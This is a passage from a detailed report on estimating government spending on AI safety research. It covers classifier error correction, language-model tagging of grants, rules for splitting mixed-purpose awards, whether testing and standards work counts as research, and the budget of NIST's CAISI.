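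Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to labels from language models and warns that the estimate becomes unstable when *r* and *f* are close.

The correction can greatly change estimates for rare categories. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police incident logs. The correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%.

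The correction is also least reliable for rare categories. If the hypothetical tagger's false-positive rate were 4%, the same 650 flagged awards would imply a true share of 3.3%, but at 6% they would imply only 0.7%. Measuring the false-positive rate to within one percentage point would require hand-labeling about 1,800 non-safety awards.

Reading only a sample of the flagged awards takes less work. If an analyst read a random 100 of the 650 and found 25 safety awards, the 95% interval for precision would run from about 18% to 34%. Multiplying these bounds by 650, then dividing by the 80% recall and the total number of awards, gives a true share between 1.4% and 2.8%. This assumes the recall is known, but measuring it still requires looking for safety awards that the tagger missed.

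For very rare categories, the analyst should also narrow the pool before applying the correction. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for pregnancies, found that the correction becomes meaningless when only about one report in a thousand is relevant. The study therefore filtered the reports and applied the correction only to those that passed, about 78% of which were relevant. A narrow count of AI safety awards could use a broad keyword search as the filter, as long as the search misses very few relevant awards.

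The error rates also have to be measured on the same pool of documents as the count. The published scores for ETO's classifier imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the non-safety articles in the validation set. Its rate across all AI articles must be lower, because it flagged only about 2% of them. Putting 2% and 13% into the formula would give a negative share of safety research. The non-safety articles in the validation set were probably harder to classify than average, since ETO had chosen many of them because they might concern safety. The precision of the 45,000 count could therefore be above or below 73.1%, and reading a random sample of the 45,000 would show which.

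A tagger may also make more mistakes on large awards than on small ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) addresses the same problem for online content, where some items reach far more people than others. It recommends drawing and weighting the test sample in the same way as the main sample. For grants, that would mean calculating recall and the false-positive rate by dollars as well as by number of awards.

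### Disciplines are easier to tag than purposes

*Machine-Learning Based Classification of Research Grant Award Records* (Alexander, Freyman and Byrnes, 2015) describes an early test on grants by SRI International, a research institute. Software grouped NSF abstracts by their wording and matched each group to the closest term in standard lists of scientific disciplines and socio-economic objectives, such as health. The researchers checked the results against NSF's own records.

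| What the software assigned | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, in eight NSF programs | 93–100% | 72–99% |
| Objective: law | 96% | 90% |
| Objective: climate | 77% | 93% |
| Objective: health | 79% | 52% |
| Objective: agriculture | 37% | 90% |

Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of reported awards to actual awards. The software would report about 2.4 times as many agriculture awards as there were, but only about two-thirds as many health awards. A single correction factor for all objectives would therefore make some of the counts worse.

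The researchers thought part of the problem was that the lists gave very few descriptive terms for each objective. NSF's records were also a poor standard for checking the results, because program officers may have assigned the application fields somewhat arbitrarily. The journal version, *Machine-learning-based classification of research grant award records* (Freyman, Byrnes and Alexander, 2016), also found that the method worked for disciplines and did relatively poorly for objectives.

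AI safety is more like an objective than a discipline. An archaeology abstract has a distinctive vocabulary, but a grant for robustness research and a grant for capabilities research may share methods, datasets and technical terms, and differ mainly in what the researchers want to achieve.

One way to capture a project's purpose is to ask its researchers. *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals* (Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues, 2025) describes an OECD classifier trained on researchers' assessments of how their work related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, such as clean energy. According to the OECD's *Government support and policies for sustainable innovation*, this training lets the classifier link basic research to a goal that the project description never mentions. A classifier trained on a similar survey about AI safety might help find interpretability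 awards that don't use the word "safety".

The OECD applied the classifier to awards in Fundstat from 19 countries and several EU programs, and divided each award's money according to the probabilities. An award with a 60% probability of relevance to one goal would contribute 60% of its money to that goal. The totals add up, but a project with a 60% chance of being relevant to a goal doesn't necessarily devote 60% of its effort to it. Researchers may also see more relevance in their work than a funder would; relatively few of those surveyed said their research related to none of the goals.

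Norway's research council instead had two or three of its own case officers label each of 559 projects by their effect on six climate and environmental categories, then trained a model to classify more than 6,500 projects. Two officers strongly disagreed about at least one category on about 20% of the labeled projects. The council wanted totals, so it tuned the model to produce roughly equal numbers of false positives and false negatives. The invented tagger, by contrast, has 490 false positives and 40 false negatives. Balancing the errors can produce an accurate total even when many projects are misclassified, but the balance may not last if the mix of projects changes.

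### Language models on grant abstracts

Several recent studies have tested language models on real grants. *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* used GPT-4o mini to decide which of 2,130 grants from a keyword search were about blood clots in the veins. The model kept 1,114, worth $506.4 million over ten years. Two human readers had labeled 163 of the grants, and adding the model as a third reader lowered kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.95 to 0.71. This implies that the model's kappa with each person was only about 0.6.

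This was a fairly easy test because about half of the grants in the pool were relevant. The paper reports kappa values but not the model's precision or recall, and kappa alone doesn't show whether $506.4 million is too high or too low.

A test on NSF awards involved a task closer to judging a grant's purpose. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to classify 8,642 education awards as theoretical, practical or balanced. With the first prompt, GPT-4 labeled too many awards balanced because their abstracts contained both theoretical and practical vocabulary. Requiring an explicit link between theory and practice for the balanced label cut this error from 15.8% of the pilot awards to 6.9%. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to label an award theoretical just because it contained words like "framework".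 A prompt for tagging AI safety grants could similarly tell the model not to count an award just because it contains "trustworthy".

Experts then labeled 600 awards without seeing the model's answers. The model's labels matched theirs on 87% of the awards, with a kappa of 0.80. It did worst on the balanced awards, finding only 123 of the 162 the experts had identified. Awards that combine safety with other aims could be similarly hard to classify. The study's record-keeping is a reason for some caution, because one table shows the sample growing from 8,428 awards to 8,715 after the last exclusion, with no explanation.

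The researchers also had the model rate its confidence, and sent the doubtful cases through a second pass and then to human reviewers. This uses reviewers' time sensibly, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. Reviewers rejected 11 of the 150 high-confidence labels they checked. A 7% error rate would be tolerable for three large classes, but in a class that makes up 2% of the pool, wrong labels could outnumber correct ones.

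These results probably understate what newer models can do. The blood-clot study used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4 is older. A better model should make fewer reading errors, but it can't recover details missing from the abstract or settle a disagreement about what counts as safety. No one appears to have published a test of a language model on a random sample of public AI awards hand-labeled for safety.

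### What a tally should publish

A reader needs the following to check a total that comes from a classifier or language model:

- the full prompt or training method, including the definition and borderline cases
- the model's name, version and settings, and the date of use
- the hand-labeled test set, with how the analyst chose it and how often the human readers agreed
- precision, recall and the false-positive rate, with intervals, by number of awards and by dollars
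- the label and amount for every award

The blood-clot study comes close. It lists the inclusion and exclusion rules, model version, date and settings, and provides the code and labeled grants, but the main thing missing is error rates.

PARIS21's *Identifying Funding towards Statistics* shows how to maintain such a tally from year to year. PARIS21, a partnership that supports statistics in developing countries, uses a trained language model to find aid projects that pay for things like censuses. The model gives each project a score between 0 and 1. A project that included a census of lions, for example, scored 0.0015. PARIS21 counts only projects that score above 0.9994, a cutoff it chose partly by reading projects near the boundary. Staff also check the largest 5% of projects by hand.

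When PARIS21 changed its method in 2025, it applied the new method to all earlier years. Without that step, an improvement in the model can look like a funding cut. If a new version of the hypothetical tagger had a false-positive rate of 4% instead of 5%, it would flag 552 awards instead of 650. The uncorrected count would fall by 15% even if the government funded the same research.

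## Dividing mixed-purpose grants and institutes

To add up spending on safety research, an analyst also needs *s*, the share of each tagged award's money that goes to safety. That share is often unclear because the same work can make an AI system both safer and more capable. For example, NSF funds an institute called ARIA to develop AI assistants that are safer, more effective and better at adapting to each user. The announcement doesn't break down the funding by aim.

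### How one project can serve both aims

Engineers can use interpretability research to prevent dangerous failures or to improve a model's performance. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the call for proposals for a program dedicated to AI safety, mentions both uses in one sentence: inspecting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behavior, and adapting that logic to improve performance.

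Robustness research has the same double effect. A driving system that handles fog and unusual road layouts causes fewer accidents, and its maker can also sell it in more places.

In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. People tend to prefer answers that are harmless, correct and well written, so the training can make a model both less dangerous and more useful.

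### Do safety benchmarks measure capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely safety benchmarks (standard tests of a safety property) track general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Their test had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
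2. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings matched.

The measure in the last step is Spearman's correlation. When no models tie, the formula is:

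ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the third and fourth models, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

The table shows some of the results. A higher benchmark score always means safer behavior, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

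| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Handling deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

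For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested largely measure capability.

Some people argue that robustness is just capability, since a self-driving car that can't handle unusual roads doesn't drive very well. Others reply that the two can be separate, just as resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent. The results on the tricky-text benchmark fit the first view, while those on the jailbreak benchmark fit the second, so an analyst shouldn't treat all robustness awards alike.

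A similar dispute concerns human preferences. A highly capable system could understand what people want and still pursue a different goal, which is a reason to treat alignment as a separate problem. But people also prefer competent assistants, so training a model to please them may mostly make it more competent. The 0.79 correlation supports this second argument for MT-Bench, but it doesn't show that all alignment research is capability research, because a project may address failures that the benchmark misses.

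The correlations can't serve as values of *s*, because a correlation of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of an award pays for capability research. The study also compared different models, whereas a research project often tries to improve one model. Ren and colleagues use the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probability estimates are, to show how this difference can matter. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, but the score may still isolate improvements in calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model.

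The study also left out interpretability, because it found no well-established benchmarks for it, and tested only models from 2024 or earlier. It suggests that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, but it didn't examine any grants. For a tally, the study is mainly useful as a warning. If an abstract measures success only by a score on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, the analyst should check whether the project does more than make a model more accurate.

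### NSF's rule for safety proposals

NSF dealt with this problem in advance in its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program by excluding proposals that would increase safety mainly by improving standard performance, such as accuracy. It also excluded proposals to work on learning systems without also focusing on safety. Applicants had to state in plain language what safety meant for their system, explain why it mattered and include a plan for testing it.

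Because reviewers applied these rules before NSF made any awards, an analyst can reasonably count each award in full. The awards should also be easy to find, since NSF told applicants to begin their proposal titles with "SLES".

The rules don't match any of the definitions used so far. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, so the earlier sample project on protecting an image classifier from an attacker would not have qualified, although it meets the middle definition. One funded project has "adversarial" in its title, but the word refers to rare traffic situations that could make a self-driving car fail.

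NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, or about $1 million each. Many concern robots, vehicles or power systems, and two deal explicitly with generative AI. Most of the money would therefore fall outside a narrow definition of AI safety research.

Some of the projects also have mixed aims. A team from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of California, Berkeley is studying how a system can balance safety risks against collecting data to learn from. Better learning could improve performance as well as safety. The exclusion applied only to projects whose safety benefit was "primarily" a by-product, so reviewers had to use judgment.

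Part of the program's money came from philanthropy. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF, which would pass the money on to researchers. NSF planned to spend $20 million on the program over two years, and according to the suggested acknowledgment for grantees, the partners' money went through NSF. If the $20 million includes the $5 million, government paid for about $15 million of the research. A tally of NSF awards would still show $20 million, and adding the philanthropic grant to it would then count $5 million twice, for a total of $25 million.

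The money might also fall into different categories in the two tallies. Open Philanthropy lists its grant under potential risks from advanced AI, which is close to the narrow definition. An analyst reading the NSF abstracts would probably put a project on power systems under the middle definition.

### Counting every relevant award in full

The simplest rule for mixed-purpose awards is to count the whole award if it has any safety aim. NIH uses the same rule for diseases and research topics. In its hypothetical example, a project called "Depression in older men with diabetes" would count in full under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. If the project cost $1 million, it would add $4 million to the sum of the four categories.

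NIH explains that leaving the project out of any of these categories would make that category's list incomplete, and that the agency has no accurate and uniform way to divide the cost. Under this rule, analysts also don't have to guess percentages, and anyone can check the list of projects behind a total.

The drawback is that the totals are easy to misread. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* warns that the category amounts don't add up to 100% of NIH-funded research and that NIH doesn't budget by category. An AI safety total made this way would count the full value of every award with a safety aim, which could be much more than the cost of the safety work.

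NIH has also shown how to handle a change of method. For fiscal 2025, it adopted a new method to reduce double counting across some funding sources, so the reported totals for some categories fell even though their funding was not cut (NIH, 2026). Where the change affected a category by 2% or more, NIH published recalculated figures for the previous two years.

### Primary purpose and the Rio markers

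Under a primary-purpose rule, each award counts once, in full, under its main purpose, so the totals for different purposes add up to the whole budget. The rule ignores secondary aims, but it can still give a higher figure for safety than apportioning. If safety takes up 60% of a $10 million award, the safety total includes $10 million under the primary-purpose rule and $6 million under apportioning.

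Foreign aid agencies have a more detailed system. Since around 2000, they have used "Rio markers" to label projects that support three UN environmental agreements, on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) sets out three scores:

- "Principal" means that the environmental aim is fundamental, and that the donor would not have funded the project without it.
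- "Significant" means that the project has another main aim, but the donor designed or adjusted it to serve the environmental one too.
- "Not targeted" means that someone checked and found no significant environmental aim.

Projects that nobody has checked are left blank instead of being marked "not targeted". A database of AI awards should make the same distinction, because otherwise an unchecked award looks like one with no safety content.

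The scores depend on a project's stated purpose, not its side effects. In one OECD example, a project helps a health system treat diseases carried by water and insects. It can count as climate adaptation if the donor designed it to address a rise in disease caused by climate change, but not if its documents never mention climate.

This could encourage donors to mention climate in every project, so the OECD tells them not to count vague declarations, steps that only limit a project's own damage, or minor additions such as plants on the roof of a renovated school. By the same reasoning, an award to build a medical chatbot shouldn't count as safety research just because the team will add a standard content filter.

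An analyst could also apply the OECD's test for "principal" to AI awards by asking whether the funder would have paid for the project without its safety aim. Projects from NSF's safety program pass easily, since the program was closed to other work. A robustness project from a general computing program might fail, because NSF could have funded it as good computer science. The test is more useful for estimating how much research a government funds *because* it cares about safety than for estimating how much safety research exists, since two projects with the same content could be classified differently. The analyst also has to guess what a funder would have done.

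A project can have more than one marker, so the OECD subtracts overlaps when it combines marker totals. Suppose $30 million of awards involve robustness and $20 million involve interpretability, with $8 million counted in both. The combined total is $30 million + $20 million − $8 million = $42 million.

### Fixed coefficients in climate spending

The OECD calls the Rio markers descriptive rather than quantitative, because each one applies to the full value of a project. But governments also report amounts of climate finance under the UN climate convention, and many convert the markers into these amounts using fixed percentages, known as coefficients.

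The OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients* (2024) found that 20 of the 30 donors that responded mainly used fixed coefficients. Nearly all of these counted the full funding of projects with a principal climate aim. For projects with a significant climate aim, most counted between 30% and 50%, but Czechia, Iceland, Poland and Slovenia counted 100%. A $10 million project with a significant climate aim would therefore count as $10 million in Poland, $4 million in Sweden and $3 million in Canada.

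Estimates for individual projects were often lower. France's main development agency assesses each project's climate share, and the most common shares for projects with a significant aim were 22% and 23%. For similar projects, Finland's most common shares were 20% for adapting to climate change and 10% for reducing emissions. A 40% share therefore seems too high for many projects, but the comparison is rough, partly because the French agency calls an aim significant whenever its share is from 5% to just under 50%.

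The European Union adapted the Rio markers for its whole budget, with coefficients of 0%, 40% and 100%. The European Commission reported €216 billion of climate spending for 2014 to 2020, or 20.1% of the budget, just above its target of 20%. The European Court of Auditors' *Climate spending in the 2014-2020 EU budget* (2022) concluded that the Commission had overstated this spending by at least €72 billion. Using the same three coefficients, the auditors estimated about €144 billion, or 13% of the budget, and called their amounts indicative.

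More than 80% of the overstatement came from agriculture. For one large group of payments to farmers, the Commission assumed that 20% of the money made a moderate contribution to climate action, and counted 40% of that share, or 8% of the payments. This added €17.5 billion to the total, although the auditors judged the contribution negligible. An analyst could make the same mistake with AI by assuming that 5% of a $2.2 billion research budget goes to safety, which would add $110 million without identifying any safety projects.

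The European Court of Auditors also found inconsistent coefficients for rail projects, which counted at 100% under one fund and at 40% under two others. Using 40% for the first fund would have cut the €15.3 billion it reported for rail by €9.2 billion. The auditors also examined 24 projects from the EU's research program and found that nine had unreasonable coefficients.

The Commission also changed some coefficients afterward. It applied newer rules to past transport and energy projects, which raised one fund's climate contribution from €11 billion to €21 billion. Without that increase, the reported total would have been about 19% of the budget, and the EU would have missed its target. This is a good reason to set coefficients before calculating a total, although it doesn't prove that the Commission made the change to meet the target.

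Finally, the Commission counted benefits to the climate without subtracting the effects of projects that might increase emissions. France, by contrast, publishes an estimate of the share of its national budget that harms the environment. Tallies of AI safety research have a similar gap if they count an award's safety work but omit its effect on capability. Whether faster progress in capability counts as harm is disputed, so it would be better to report capability work separately than to subtract it.

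### Reported fractions

A funder can ask for the safety share of each project instead of using one coefficient for every mixed award. The OECD does something similar for aid, letting donors assign a project up to ten economic sector codes with shares that must add up to 100%. The United Kingdom estimates climate finance by assessing the individual components of each program.

Fractions avoid double counting and can reflect differences between projects. They work best when a project has separate parts, such as one team testing a robot's safety and another improving its grip. They work less well when one experiment serves both aims, because the safety work has no separate cost to measure. Reported fractions may also be guesses, as the round AI percentages in the US budget tables suggest. Researchers may also exaggerate the safety share if they think the funder wants more safety work.

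As a compromise, an analyst could read the full proposals for a sample of 50 mixed awards, estimate the safety share of each, and apply the dollar-weighted average to the rest. This would still be wrong for many individual awards, but it should give a better total than assuming an arbitrary 40%.

### TRAILS under five rules

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) shows how much the choice of rule can matter. NSF and NIST jointly fund it, with a total of $20 million over five years from June 2023, according to the University of Maryland's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, which gives the award's abstract. Its two overall goals are to change how people design AI systems, so that communities can make informed choices about them, and to develop best practices for industry and government.

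The abstract describes four lines of research, along with education and training:

- Social values: involving affected communities in developing AI
- Technical design: algorithms for transparency and trust, and tools that make AI systems more robust and easier to understand
- Perceptions: ways to measure whether people find AI systems interpretable and explainable
- Governance: studying how institutions regulate data and technology
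- Education: courses and recruitment, from secondary school to executive level

The middle definition counts technical design and perceptions as safety research. The broad definition counts all four lines of research, but not education. The narrow definition gives a total of zero under every rule, because the abstract mentions no severe risks from advanced AI.

The abstract doesn't break down the budget, so the fractions in the table are based on an assumed $4 million for each of the five parts. The fixed coefficient is 100% for a main aim and 40% for a secondary one, as in the EU.

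| Rule | Middle total, $ million | Broad total, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Full count for any safety aim | 20 | 20 |
| Primary purpose | 0 | 20 |
| Fixed coefficient | 8 | 20 |
| Fractions, assuming equal parts | 8 | 16 |
| Full count only if the funders would not have paid without the safety aim | 0 | 20 |

Under the middle definition, the primary-purpose total is zero because the abstract is mostly about participation, public trust and governance, and technical reliability is only one part of the work. The last row is also zero because NSF and NIST would probably have funded an institute on those subjects even without the robustness and interpretability research. Under the broad definition, trustworthy AI is the institute's whole purpose, so all the money counts under nearly every rule.

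The two middle totals of $8 million match only because two of five equal parts happen to make 40%. If technical design received half the budget and perceptions a tenth, the fraction method would give $12 million. A stricter reader might exclude the perceptions research as a study of people rather than AI systems, which would reduce the equal-parts total to $4 million.

The rule chosen for this one institute can change a middle total by $20 million, as much as NSF planned to spend on the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program.

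The amount also depends on when the analyst checks the records. HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record, shows $17.2 million committed by September 2025. A tally that took $20 million from NSF's records and then added NIST's share from NIST's budget would count that share twice.

With more detailed records, an analyst could avoid assuming that the parts are equal. UMIACS's *TRAILS Announces Third Round of Seed Funding* (2025), from a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports that TRAILS has awarded seed grants to smaller projects. An analyst could classify those projects and use the grant amounts to estimate the safety share of that part of the budget. If the seed grants come out of the $20 million, the tally shouldn't also count them as separate awards.

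## Do government testing, evaluation and standards work count?

Governments also employ people to test AI models and write standards for them. Little of this work appears in grant databases, so an analyst has to estimate it from budgets that rarely separate research from everything else.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests companies' models before and after release. It also develops test methods, publishes studies and provides Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. It funds outside researchers, for example through the Alignment Project, which companies, philanthropies and other public bodies also support.

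The closest US equivalent is CAISI, the testing center at NIST. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the 2026 budget documents use the old one. CAISI does only part of NIST's AI work. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, updated September 2026) lists that work as research and development, testing and evaluation, writing guidelines and standards, and putting best practices into use.

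### Where the OECD draws the line

Public bodies and consumer organizations often run laboratories to test products and check that they meet standards. The OECD's rules for research statistics do not count standard testing and benchmarking in these laboratories as research, but they do count the time staff spend devising new or substantially improved test methods. The rules also exclude routine checks that companies are following regulations and the maintenance of national standards. Routine tests are excluded even if researchers carry them out.

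The same procedure can count as research or not, depending on its purpose. In one of the OECD's examples, blood tests for medical checkups are not research, but a special program of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. The program is meant to find out something nobody yet knows about the drug, whereas a doctor uses a checkup to learn about one patient.

An AI institute that gives the same 500 questions to every new model and records the scores is doing routine testing. If its staff study whether high scores predict dangerous behavior in real use, they are doing research, even if they use the same questions and models.

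To count toward a safety total, work must be research and must also meet the chosen definition of safety. A new way to measure how much a model speeds up office work could be good research but have nothing to do with safety. The table applies both tests, using the middle definition.

| Activity | Research under the OECD's rules? | What to include in a safety total |
|---|---|---|
| Running an existing benchmark on another model | No, unless it is part of a research project | Usually nothing |
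| Developing a new evaluation method | Yes, if it meets the five criteria for research | The full cost, if the method measures a safety property |
| Drafting a standard | Partly | Experiments done for the standard, if they concern safety |
| Publishing a study | Yes, if it reports new findings | The research and the original report, if they concern safety |
| Funding an outside project | Yes for the project, no for managing the grant | The award, counted once |

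Standards work is the hardest activity to classify. In a passage about preparing factories for production, the OECD counts the development of new methods and standards as research, but it excludes maintaining existing standards. A standard that only records what most AI developers already do adds little knowledge. If a committee finds that nobody knows which of two tests better predicts failures, experiments to settle the question would be research, though the committee's meetings and editing would not.

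Publishing the results of routine testing doesn't make the testing research. A public table of benchmark scores may be very useful to buyers, but producing the scores takes the same work whether or not they are published.

US budget reporting treats standards work as research more readily than the OECD's rules do. The National Science and Technology Council counts the development of standards, benchmarks and evaluation frameworks as AI research, and lists wide adoption of AI as one of the aims. An analyst who follows the OECD's rules may therefore get a lower figure for NIST than NIST reports.

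### Does testing before release count?

As a possible shortcut, an analyst could count all tests of AI models before release and exclude most later ones. This would follow the OECD's convention for clinical trials of new drugs. Statisticians may treat the first three phases, which take place before the maker gets permission to manufacture the drug, as research. The fourth phase, which takes place afterward, counts only if it brings a further scientific or technological advance.

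This rule would be easy to apply, but the comparison is weak. Researchers design a clinical trial to answer an open question about a treatment, whereas an institute may run only familiar benchmarks on an unreleased model. The OECD also says that building a prototype to get a technical or legal certificate isn't research, and some pre-release testing of AI may be closer to certification than to a trial. A team studying a released model, on the other hand, could discover a new kind of failure. It makes more sense to classify testing by what the testers were trying to learn than by when they ran the test.

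### The case for counting most of it

The best argument for a generous count is that the science of AI evaluation is young. A laboratory that tests bicycle helmets can use the same procedure for years, but AI testers often have no accepted way to measure, for example, whether a model would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The tests they develop also stop being informative once every new model passes them. Much of what looks like routine testing may therefore involve inventing methods.

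The OECD's rules give this argument some support. They count new methods for common tasks, and under them repeating an earlier result can be novel if it reveals possible discrepancies. An institute would be doing research if it reran a well-known safety benchmark and found that the benchmark mostly measured general capability, as Ren and colleagues did for several benchmarks.

Evaluations can also help other researchers by giving them specific failures to explain or fix, such as a way around a model's safeguards. But outsiders can't use findings they can't read, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) reports that the US center has stopped publishing its research. Unpublished work can still qualify, since the OECD accepts restrictions on publication as long as researchers record their methods and results so that others could use them, but outside analysts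 can't check how much of that work is new.

I think the argument from youth supports counting the development of evaluations, but not every use of them.

 The hundredth run of a test is routine even if the test is only a year old.

### What else a testing body's budget pays for

The opposing argument is that a testing body is a government office as well as a laboratory, so its budget may also pay for advice to ministers, support for regulators, national security work, international meetings, payroll and rent. The OECD excludes close support for policy, such as policy advice and dealing with the press, but includes research that gives decision makers thorough knowledge of a subject. A study of how AI agents fail would therefore count, but briefing a minister on it would not. PBS News reports that officials at the US center were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Any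 time they spend on such reports would probably count as policy support.

CAISI's own priorities show how much of a testing body's work can lie outside safety. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI
- tracking competition between the United States and China
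- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Only secure deployment clearly overlaps with the middle definition. Protecting AI from adversaries could mean making models harder to manipulate, which would count, or keeping spies from stealing them, which would not. Tracking competition with China resembles the continuing security analysis that the OECD groups with policy-related studies. Adoption is a different aim from safety, although companies may adopt AI faster if they trust it.

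For bodies that mix research with other work, the OECD's rule depends on the body's main purpose. If a body mainly does research, its testing counts when it primarily serves that research. If it mainly does something else, such as testing products, statisticians should separate out the research and count only that. The UK institute calls itself a research organization, which favors applying the first rule, but that rule would still exclude testing done mainly to inform ministers.

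Administration needs its own rule because the OECD doesn't treat it as research but includes an allowance for it in the cost of research. Suppose a testing body spends $8 million on technical work and $2 million on general administration. If a quarter of the technical work is safety research, that research costs $2 million directly. Adding a quarter of the administrative spending brings the total to $2.5 million.

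### When an institute passes money on

An institute that funds outside research can appear in a tally twice, once through its own budget and again through the awards it makes. The OECD avoids part of this problem by counting the work that research grants pay for as research, but not the raising, management and distribution of those grants.

An analyst can follow the same principle by subtracting the grants before estimating the institute's own research:

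in-house safety research = (*B* − *G*) × *s*

Here *B* is the institute's budget, *G* is the money it passes on as grants, and *s* is the share of the remainder that goes to safety research. With a budget of $60 million, $15 million in grants and a share of 40%, in-house safety research comes to $18 million. If all the grants are for safety, the total is $33 million. Adding the grants to the institute's whole budget would give $75 million, which is more than the institute had.

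Funding partners complicate the subtraction because awards may include private money, as they did in NSF's safety program. The Alignment Project also has mixed funding, so its awards can't all be counted as UK government spending. An institute may also set money aside in one year and choose the recipients in the next, so the analyst should subtract the grants in the year they appear in the tally.

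NIST, which houses CAISI, is one of the agencies that report money under the US category for AI research, so adding CAISI's budget to the category total could count the same money twice.

### How much of CAISI's budget can be split

The explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through CAISI. The common summary, that CAISI received $10 million and the rest of NIST's AI research $45 million, is more exact than this wording.

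The $55 million is therefore a minimum and the $10 million is a maximum, and the $45 million is only the difference between them. If NIST gave CAISI $6 million, it would have at least $49 million left for its other AI work.

The explanatory statement matters because the law refers to it. According to the Congressional Record (2026), it has the same effect on how agencies allocate the money as a statement written by a conference committee, the group that normally settles differences between House and Senate bills. Federal Budget IQ adds that agencies must follow the statement's directions and get the committees' approval before cutting a listed program. Earlier House and Senate reports carry the same weight unless the final statement or the law contradicts them, according to excerpts in the National Academies' *Commerce, Justice, Science; Energy and Water Development; and Interior and Environment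 Appropriations* (2026), so an analyst looking for instructions about CAISI should check those reports too.

Even so, these documents don't establish what CAISI spent. Agencies had 45 days after the law took effect to submit spending plans, but in June, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed NIST's 2026 plan as "under Executive Branch review". NIST's 2027 plan also gives CAISI a starting level of $11.0 million, above the $10 million maximum. The center may have had money from elsewhere in NIST, or the two figures may cover slightly different things.

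Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a measure to put the center into law and authorize funding for it. An authorization allows Congress to provide money later, so it shouldn't be counted as spending.

The table shows how far the 2026 documents divide the money. The total for NIST comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee.

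| Part of the 2026 budget | $ million |
|---|---|
| All of NIST | 1,847 |
| NIST's AI research and measurement science | At least 55 |
| CAISI | Up to 10 |
| CAISI's research, standards and testing, separately | No amounts given |
| CAISI's safety work and its other work, separately | No amounts given |

Any split of CAISI's funding among its activities is a guess. If the center received the full $10 million and spent it equally on its five priorities, each would get $2 million. If both security priorities count as safety and half of the work on them is new research, safety research would come to $2 million. Counting only secure deployment would reduce that to $1 million, and a strict narrow definition could reduce it to zero.

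Counting all of CAISI's funding would add $10 million, about as much as NSF planned to spend each year on its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. Counting all of NIST's AI research would add at least $55 million, so classifying the other $45 million or more affects the total much more than classifying CAISI does. Some of that other money may pay for work on robustness or interpretability, but the explanatory statement describes it only as AI research and measurement science.

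The choice will matter more if CAISI grows. NIST's planned increase for 2027 would add $17 million to a tally that counts the whole center. If a fifth of the new money went to safety research, as in the $2 million estimate, funding for that research would rise by $3.4 million. Staff hours recorded by activity would replace most of these assumptions, and NIST could publish them without revealing any test results.

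## Counting donated compute, model access and data

Some researchers receive in-kind (non-monetary) support, such as time on public supercomputers, credits for companies' cloud services, access to AI models that aren't open to the public, datasets, and advice from expert staff. A cash-only tally leaves this support out. Counting it requires a monetary value for each item, even though the researcher paid nothing.

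Compute, or processing power, is the easiest kind of donation to measure. Providers usually count it in GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the type of chip that does most of the calculation in modern AI, and a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour.

### The US research resource pilot

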